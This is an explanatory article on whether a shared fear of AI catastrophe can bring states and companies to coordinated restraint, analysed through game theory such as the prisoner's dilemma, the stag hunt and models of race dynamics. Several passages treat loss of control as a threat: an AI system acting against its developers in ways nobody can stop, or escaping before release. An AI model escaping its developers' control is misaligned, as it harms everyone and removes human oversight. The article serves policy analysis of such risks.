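# Complete global coordination on AI: whether a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe can produce it, and whether it is needed

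## What complete coordination on AI would mean

Complete global coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that every actor able to cause a worldwide AI catastrophe keeps to compatible limits, whether or not they have agreed on them. Nothing like it exists yet. The idea matters most in debates about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically or militarily important domains, because a single careless developer of it might harm the whole world. Some people who worry about this want a treaty. Others hope fear will be enough, since a government or company that would suffer in the disaster has its own reason to hold back.

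The debate is about whether a shared interest can replace an agreement, and whether AI needs complete coordination to go well or looser coordination would be enough. A shared interest here is an outcome that each actor wants to avoid for its own reasons, despite their other disagreements. Proposals differ widely on how much coordination is needed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "some degree of coordination" among the leading development efforts. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, halting the race would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments.

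### Whom the limits cover, what they forbid, how firmly they hold

Coordination on AI is complete when it includes every actor who could use AI to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It does not need to include a hospital that uses AI only to read scans. The set of actors who must be included can change over time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. OpenAI observed in 2023 that the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was rising. Coordination that is complete one year could therefore be incomplete the next, even if nobody breaks a promise. Some proposals do not try to include every such actor. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International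 Security*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, which would enforce standards that make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones.

The limits themselves can vary just as much. A narrow limit might forbid one use, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. OpenAI suggested capping how fast frontier capability may grow each year and inspecting any project above a threshold of capability or compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), while leaving projects below the threshold unrestricted. A moratorium goes further and halts a defined kind of development until stated conditions are met. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hardly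 anyone proposes to limit all AI, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a broad treaty is infeasible because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are almost impossible to tell apart.

Limits can differ and still be compatible, but they must leave no capable actor free to take the action that would cause the catastrophe. Suppose one country caps the size of training runs while another restricts only the public release of finished systems. A company in the second country could still train a system that escapes before release, even if both countries keep their own rules.

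Coordination also varies in how firmly it binds the parties. A public promise puts only the promiser's reputation at stake, and Katzke and Futerman class it as a relatively weak commitment. Verification, which means checking that another party keeps to a limit, adds a risk of exposure. Enforcement adds a penalty, which some would make severe. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of stopping superintelligence, which says states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. How firm complete coordination needs to be depends on why the actors are holding back.

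### Two routes

One route to coordination is explicit agreement. Two bakeries in a small town would do better if both closed on Sundays, since they would sell about as much bread in six days and the bakers would get some rest. But either could take the other's customers by opening alone. So the bakers sign an agreement, and each walks past the other's shop on Sundays to check that it is closed.

On the other route, each rival restrains itself because it fears the same outcome. For example, most drivers stop at a red light even when no police are around, because they don't want a crash. They have no agreement with the drivers on the cross street and may even dislike them.

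The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), distinguished two situations that states face. In one, they share an interest in a good outcome that independent choices will not produce, and they need formal collaboration with monitoring for cheating. In the other, they share an aversion to a bad outcome, and a convention can be enough because it enforces itself. Stein calls a convention self-enforcing only if the harm from defecting is immediate and comes from the defection itself, so the threat that others will respond later does not count. A driver who runs a red light into traffic meets this test, and so, more or less, does a laboratory that loses control of its own superintelligence, but a government that holds back only because a rival might retaliate does not.

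The comparison with traffic makes the second route look more promising than it is, though. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape, whereas every driver has seen a crash or its wreckage. A developer who gets away with building a superintelligence may also gain a great deal, while running a red light saves only a few seconds.

Coordination is possible without a treaty, since conventions can arise without anyone meeting to agree on them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing social conventions. *Regime dynamics* (Young, 1982) sorts international orders into these two types, spontaneous and negotiated, and a third, imposed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had roughly an imposed order in mind in 2024 when he urged the United States to race ahead on AI and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. If that worked, it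 would also fit the definition of complete coordination.

In practice the two main routes overlap. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible "even where formal regulation proves elusive". Yet the same article endorses a light global compact with shared definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards, which would itself be a limited agreement.

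### Who would have to hold back

The United States government controls export permits and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It can also regulate at home, where, as Chatham House notes, many of the largest AI companies are based. The Chinese government regulates China's own developers and decides what outsiders may inspect. Chatham House judges that the Chinese government cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters of an AI system) and training processes. By August 2026, both governments appeared to be exploring guardrails for AI.

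The leading companies decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI risk, asks what would stop the heads of four of them, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, from agreeing to pause, given that all four say AI could be a huge danger to humanity. But a pause among those four would leave out Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

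Chip makers control the supply of compute. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a few firms could slow every large project by slowing deliveries, though they have little control over chips already sold. Other states control the laboratories and data centres on their territory. A 2020 survey, now dated, found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking work that matters economically and militarily. Few of those countries could build superintelligence soon. Katzke and Futerman think the first project would need a rich state that controls AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants, which points to the United States with its allies, and possibly China.

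The last group is the users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Each user controls a private copy that neither the developer nor its government can recall.

So which actors matter depends on the catastrophe. The list may be short for now for superintelligence, but it could be very long for biological weapons. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees the main threat from AGI as individuals and small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction.

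### Which dangers everybody shares

| Catastrophe | How it could happen | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways that nobody can stop | Everybody, the developer included |
| Engineered pandemic | AI helps a state or a small group to design and spread a pathogen | Potentially everybody, since infection crosses borders |
| War between great powers | A state misjudges a rival's strength in a crisis, or attacks to stop its AI project | Both sides, and bystanders too if the war turns nuclear |
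| Being overtaken | A rival builds superintelligence first and dominates | Mainly the loser of the race |

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call loss of control a "public cost" because it falls on both the developer and its rival. They contrast it with a "safe loss", in which the rival wins the race and its system stays under control. The loser misses out on supremacy but survives, and might enjoy some of the benefits.

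Not everyone would accept that a safe loss is the milder outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes, and opposes, the view that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Someone who holds this view most fears an outcome that Beijing would not consider a catastrophe, so there is little common fear to appeal to.

War is harder to classify. Both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and its capabilities are hard to measure, so two states could each enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. A state might also attack because it feared that a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Fearon doubts that AI could do this, because states can use decoys and mobile launchers and because the capability could not be tested realistically.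 Karl Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that even a mistaken fear can start a war.

Even a controlled superintelligence could hurt people on the winning side. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever commanded it would hold so much domestic power that liberal democracy would probably not survive. That danger falls on citizens, so the rulers who decide whether to race might not take it into account.

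Countries can share an interest in avoiding one danger and still act on another that they don't share. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. This conclusion depends heavily on treating them as equally bad. If the whole 20 percent were the chance of Chinese dominance, a government that considered loss of control more than twice as bad as dominance would hold back.

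Leaders also have no reason to fear an AI catastrophe unless they believe one could happen. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. But Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it.

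### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, helps show when a common fear is enough to produce coordination. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is Ann's.

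| | Ben goes to Ann's favourite | Ben goes to Ben's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to Ann's favourite** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann goes to Ben's favourite** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

There are two equilibria, one at each shop. If both are at Ben's favourite, Ann's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if she left, so she stays, although she would have preferred to meet at the other shop. The theory does not predict which shop they will choose.

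An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma each side does better by going its own way whatever the other does, and yet both prefer mutual restraint to the result. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom gains by confessing. The bakeries have the same structure:

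| | Second bakery closes | Second bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First bakery closes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First bakery opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second bakery closes, the first gets 4 by opening and 3 by closing. If the second opens, the first gets 2 by opening and 1 by closing. The first does better by opening either way, and so does the second, so both open and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Each baker can work out the better choice from their own payoffs alone. Trust does not help, because a baker who is certain that the other shop will close still gets more by opening. Only a change to the payoffs, such as a fine for opening, can help.

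The stag hunt looks similar but leads to very different behavior. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing.

| | Second hunter goes for the stag | Second hunter goes for a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter goes for the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter goes for a hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

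Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hares would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium. Each hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do. If he puts the chance of the other's cooperation at *p*, he can expect 4*p* from the stag and is sure of 3 from a hare, so the stag is worth hunting only if *p* is at least 75 percent. If each hunter's share of the stag were worth 12, *p* would have to be at least 25 percent.

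Katzke and Futerman use this feature to argue that states could hold back from superintelligence without perfect verification, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. The arithmetic supports this only if the loss from cooperating alone stays fixed. Suppose the lone stag hunter is gored and gets −24 instead of 0. Even with a stag worth 12 to each hunter, the required confidence that the other will cooperate rises back to 75 percent. A state that fears lasting subordination if it alone holds back is in a similar position.

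Critics of a moratorium usually describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by racing even when all can foresee the outcome. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a stag hunt. Both sides consider the same states and much the same dangers, but they disagree about whether a state would still prefer to race if it knew its rival would hold back. The race models are attempts to quantify this preference.

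## When a shared danger makes restraint the selfish choice

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes a well-known argument that rivals cannot hold back. Aschenbrenner reasons that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. If the race is close, he argues, any arms control would be "extremely unstable" because a country could easily break out of it. In his account, the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because they left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could have gained the upper hand by rushing to build more. He compares a ban on superintelligence to a world with no nuclear weapons, where anyone who secretly built a few could threaten everybody else.

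This argument mixes two motives. A state might race out of temptation, to gain the advantage for itself, or out of fear, to stop a rival from gaining it. Temptation makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, while fear alone makes it a stag hunt. A large enough shared danger can remove the temptation. Whether it can also remove the fear depends on whether a state that holds back alone makes the world any safer.

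### A cost that both sides pay

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose between developing AGI carefully and accelerating at the expense of safety. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

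Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Two careful countries can each expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. A country that accelerates alone wins 70 percent of the time, so it can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, less the cost. Its careful rival can expect 4.4, less the cost.

| | Second country is careful | Second country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First country is careful** | 6, 6 | 4.4 − *c*, 7.6 − *c* |
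| **First country accelerates** | 7.6 − *c*, 4.4 − *c* | 6 − *c*, 6 − *c* |

If the second country is careful, the first gains 1.6 by accelerating but also triggers the loss *c*, so it is tempted only if *c* is below 1.6. In general, the gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With *c* at 1, each country would get 6.6 by accelerating alone instead of 6 by staying careful, so both accelerate and end up with 5. With *c* at 3, a country with a careful rival would get only 4.6 by accelerating, so it stays careful and keeps its 6.

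Fear is harder to remove as a reason to accelerate. If the second country accelerates, the first incurs *c* whatever it does, and its payoff is still 1.6 higher if it accelerates too. A mutual race therefore remains an equilibrium however large *c* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses a different model, goes further, concluding that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone.

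In the RAND model the size of the cost, *c*, does matter, because it changes how much trust a careful country needs. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also careful exceeds 1.6 divided by *c*. That threshold is 10 percent when *c* is 16, 53 percent when *c* is 3, and 94 percent when *c* is 1.7. The game is already a stag hunt at 1.7, but a government would have to be almost certain that its rival would be careful too before it held back.

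### When countries can punish a cheat

Governments and companies often revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. One strategy they consider is the grim trigger, in which both countries are careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

The threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the numbers above still hold, with *c* at 1, but AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round and AI earns nothing before then. A country that breaks the arrangement has a 10 percent chance of getting AGI at once, worth 6.6, and a 90 percent chance of ending up in a permanent race, worth 5. Breaking the arrangement is therefore worth 5.16 on average, while staying careful is worth 6. For restraint to last, *c* now has to exceed only 0.16, which is the old threshold of 1.6 multiplied by the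 chance that AGI arrives in a single round.

Cooperation is easier to sustain if countries earn more from ordinary AI products while they are all cautious than while they all race, and if a country that accelerates alone does not profit much in the meantime. Real markets may not meet either condition, since a company that releases a better product sooner will often earn more.

The arrangement also depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. If AGI had a 70 percent chance of arriving in the next round, the cost would have to exceed 1.12 for restraint to hold, so the same two countries would race. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout, that a country could cheat and win before anyone could punish it. The model may understate the problem because it keeps the chance of AGI arriving the same whatever the countries do, while a crash programme would presumably bring AGI closer. A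 country also cannot punish cheating that it fails to detect, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification so heavily.

Cooperation would fail if both countries knew which round was the last. In that round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

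In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND paper, however, repeated play makes the rivalry between the United States and China worse. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Destabilising "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike also worsen the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

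### How likely the catastrophe has to be

The cost *c* combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy lecturer, separates the two. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI does not allow deterrence the way nuclear weapons do. A state can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same act as firing it. A state that abstains from building it therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded, in a passage the post quotes, that the logic of deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

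In the post's model, each side's payoff is zero if nobody builds. A state that builds first and keeps control gains *W*, and its rival loses the same amount. With probability *q*, the winner loses control and both sides lose *D*. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average, which is worse than not building once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Ash's 50 percent threshold is right if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 percent. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more.

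The formula does not include the damage from losing the race, so the post infers that fear of being beaten, however strong, can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the fear still affects how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 20 percent. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times that bad, it has to be 71 percent sure. Trust matters most near the threshold. At an 11 percent probability of doom, even a state with the milder view of losing needs to be 90 percent sure of its rival, so a pause becomes conceivable at 10 percent but is still very fragile there.

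One commenter objected that *W* might be as large as *D*, or larger. Someone who wins control of a superintelligence might expect to direct the resources of the reachable universe. More selfishly, an ageing leader might hope that fast progress would let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If winning were twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold would rise to 67 percent. The post's author replied that most decision-makers in government don't think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may well do so. The commenter expected officials to start thinking about it around the time they start taking extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

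This weakens the case for restraint. The post calls its nine-to-one ratio a conservative guess but gives no evidence about how leaders would weigh the two outcomes. A change in belief that raises *D* could also raise *W*. Aschenbrenner's argument has the same form, with military dominance in place of long life.

### Whether holding back alone makes anyone safer

In the RAND model and in the post, a state that holds back while its rival races does nothing to reduce the danger, so a mutual race remains an equilibrium in both. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) varies this assumption in a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. A developer that starts the process gains 1, but each process does expected damage *r* to both developers.

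Suppose that the damage adds up, so that two processes do twice the harm of one. Starting a process then earns a developer 1 and costs it *r*, whatever the other developer does. There are three cases:

- If *r* is below 0.5, both start, and both are better off than if neither had.
- If *r* is between 0.5 and 1, both start, and both are worse off. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- If *r* is above 1, neither starts, even if it expects the other to go ahead.

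In the last case, starting would be foolish for each developer whether or not the others started, so they need neither trust nor a treaty to hold back.

Now suppose that the damage does not add up at all. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no risk. With *r* at 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | Second developer starts | Second developer abstains |
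|---|---|---|
| **First developer starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **First developer abstains** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. If the other developer abstains, abstaining is better, since 0 beats −0.5. If the other starts, starting is better, since the damage will happen anyway and the developer's own benefit raises its payoff from −1.5 to −0.5.

Conitzer compares AI developers to two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house really is flammable, a single candle will burn it all down. Neither tenant would light one if they lived there alone, but once the neighbour's candle is burning, going without one won't save the house. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in this situation, since the natural starting point is a house with no candles burning. The best explanation he can think of is habit. Perhaps the tenants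 had always lit tiny, harmless candles, and still expected each other to light candles after the shops began to sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect everyone to push ahead because everyone always has.

He thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Much depends on the source of the danger. If the main risk is a careless mistake, two projects create roughly twice as many opportunities for one as a single project, so a developer that stops alone does some good. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a single project is enough to cause the disaster and a second adds little risk. The people most pessimistic about control therefore have the strongest reason to want everyone to stop, but the weakest selfish reason to stop alone.

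### When a careful developer can still win

A state that holds back could also reduce the danger by winning the race anyway with a safe system. Roussel and colleagues include this possibility in their model, where each of two states either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while a paused state that wins always has a safe one. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*. *W* ranges from 0, where the loser of the race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

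A state's chance of winning depends on its lead, Δ, and on how uncertain the race is, σ. If both states make the same choice, that chance is *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 0.5 for equal rivals. In the formulas, a state that pauses while its rival races loses 0.15 on the same scale as the lead. With equal rivals and σ at 0.1, a lone pauser still wins 18 percent of the time.

Each state then has two thresholds. Write *s* for the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost from racing. A state prefers to pause alongside a paused rival if

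*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

With equal rivals, *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, which they call Trust, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. In a fourth situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

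The table gives the values of *C* that lead to each situation. Unless it says otherwise, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| One side leads by 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
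| One side leads by 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A smaller prize for winning the race makes restraint easier. So does a more uncertain outcome, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

A small lead makes a joint pause harder to reach, because the laggard is tempted to catch up and will not pause until *C* reaches 2.8. But it also makes the pause more secure. Once *C* is above 4.3, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, does better to pause too. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause and still have a 62 percent chance of beating a laggard that races. Trust no longer matters, though the laggard might still gamble.

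These results give the fearful state a selfish reason to hold back alone, which the RAND model and the post do not. At a *C* of 9, a state that pauses alone has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, which it values more than an even chance of winning recklessly. In the RAND model, a careful country can also win after its rival accelerates, but both countries still suffer the full harm.

The result depends on what "pause" means, though. Roussel and colleagues present it as a moratorium, but in their formulas one state always wins, even when both pause, so somebody still builds superintelligence, only more slowly and without danger. This describes a joint commitment to careful development better than a lasting ban. Under a ban, a state that complied while its rival cheated would have no chance of winning, so the reason to hold back alone would vanish. The lower threshold would also move,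 to a point that depends on how much each state values a world without superintelligence, which the model does not include.

The 15 percent risk is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys measure how many researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, which does not establish a figure of 15 percent. With a 5 percent risk and equal rivals, the same formulas give thresholds of 2.9 and 5.2. The smaller risk makes it easier to pause alone because the formulas tie speed to risk, so a racer that takes less risk also gains less ground.

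### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, without estimating any of these quantities. They start from a premise that advocates of racing have to accept, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. If that is true, they argue, an uncontrolled superintelligence could also defeat the state that built it. An advantage so large would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. A rival that saw the project coming would also have reason to attack it.

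In the terms of the RAND model, *A* and *c* rise together. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent and list this as a limitation. If *A* rose from 10 to 20 in the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.6, and the game would remain a stag hunt only if *c* was above 3.6. Katzke and Futerman think the danger grows faster than the prize, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument therefore shows that racing is riskier than its advocates suppose, but does not quite show that it is a mistake.

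Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than an 11 percent chance of holding back too.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises could make a state confident enough that its rival will abstain, because no penalty a state could credibly accept for breaking its promise would outweigh its own survival. They prefer verification, which works without changing the payoffs. In their example, the United States builds because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build if the United States doesn't, which is higher than the 10 percent risk of losing control. If inspections brought that chance down to 5 percent, the United States would do better to abstain.

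They also suggest that two states might need little monitoring if each could show the other that it was rational, since a rational state has no reason to cheat. This seems too hopeful, because in a stag hunt two rational states can end up racing only because each doubts that the other trusts it.

### What all these models assume

Companies and governments are building AI as fast as they can, but this doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026) makes this point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She imagines rival cities that each rush to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before the others can, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A race is also one of the two equilibria of a stag hunt. So the present rush could be the result of a prisoner's dilemma, a lack of trust or a mistake.

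The models assume that both sides see the same danger, and restraint can fail if they don't. Suppose that in the RAND example one government believes that *c* is 3 and the other that it is 1. The sceptical government accelerates whatever the other does. If the worried government knows this, it accelerates too, because in that model holding back alone gains it nothing. Roussel and colleagues argue from polls and official statements that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, but in this example restraint is an equilibrium only if both governments perceive that higher cost.

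They also assume two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational.

Finally, Roussel and colleagues treat each state as if it were one person, though they concede that real policy comes out of many smaller contests inside a country, such as American parties competing for the presidency every four years. A president who faces an election next year may care more about a visible lead over China than about a disaster that would probably happen under a successor, even if the opposite choice would be better for the country.

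## Why the same danger can fail to slow anyone down

Suppose two states are about to finish AGI, and each thinks its system has a one in five chance of causing a global disaster. Each can deploy now or wait. If one waits and its rival deploys, the disaster is just as likely, and the state that waited has also lost the race. So each deploys, and would do so even if the disaster were ten times worse.

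David Tan, a finance researcher, turned this reasoning into a model in *The Suicide Region* (December 2025), which he revised in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If he is right, fear of a shared catastrophe cannot hold anyone back, however bad it would be.

### A loss that cancels out

In the model, two players compete to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces something worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise the system causes a ruin that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

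- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The chance that AGI will be safe rises with the time spent on safety research, but each extra year adds less than the one before. If eight years of research made AGI 80 percent likely to be safe, another eight would raise that to 96 percent.

The leader's and the follower's payoffs both include the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player would rather lead than follow if (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is larger than *I*. The value of *V* at which the two are equal is the preemption threshold, which doesn't depend on *D*. Above it, each player would rather deploy than let the other do so.

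*D* does affect two other thresholds. Above the survival threshold, the leader does better by deploying than if nobody deployed, which would give both players zero. Above the social threshold, the two players combined do better than if nobody deployed. Suppose *I* is 1, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0) and AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe.

| Threshold | Formula | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
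| Preemption | *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Survival | (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π) | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Social | (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π | 6.25 | 51.25 |

If *V* is 3 and *D* is 10, the leader can expect 2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6 and the follower −2. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead and lose 0.6 than follow and lose 2. If *V* is 5, the leader gains 1 and the follower still loses 2, a combined loss of 1.

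Tan calls the gap between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". In the example, it is 2.5 wide when *D* is 10 and 25 wide when *D* is 100. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would make these widths negative, but its claim that the region grows with *D* is correct.) A larger catastrophe makes more of the deployments that would have happened anyway irrational, but it does not make anyone deploy sooner.

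Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, calculates that the region exists only if *D* exceeds *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). In a winner-takes-all race this threshold is zero, so any danger is enough for the region to exist. If the follower kept a fifth of the value, *D* would have to exceed about 1.7 in the example.

### Why nuclear weapons are different

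Fear of a shared catastrophe seems to have worked during the Cold War, so Tan applies the same reasoning to a nuclear first strike. Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and *D* is the cost of retaliation if it doesn't. Peace is worth zero, so a state strikes only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. This threshold rises with *D*. With the numbers above, it is 3.75 when *D* is 10 and 26.25 when *D* is 100. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to cut π to 10 percent, the threshold is 100 even when *D* is 10.

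The figures of 3.75 and 26.25 match the survival thresholds for AGI. The two cases differ only in what a state expects to happen if it waits. The nuclear state expects peace, while the AGI developer expects its rival to deploy. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that the risk of ruin then becomes a "cost of doing business".

This difference comes partly from what each side expects its rival to do. A government convinced that enemy missiles are about to launch no longer expects peace either, so the horror of nuclear war stops being a reason for it to wait. An AGI developer that expects its rival to hold back is in much the same position as a nuclear power in peacetime.

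### When each side thinks it is the safer one

So far both players have been equally likely to deploy a safe system. If a player believes that its own system is safer, the ruin terms no longer cancel. With *S* at zero, its gain from leading instead of following is

π(own)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(own) − π(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It makes players who think their own system is safer than their rival's race harder the more they worry about catastrophe. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 percent. With *D* at 10, its preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625. With *D* at 20, it falls to zero, so the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

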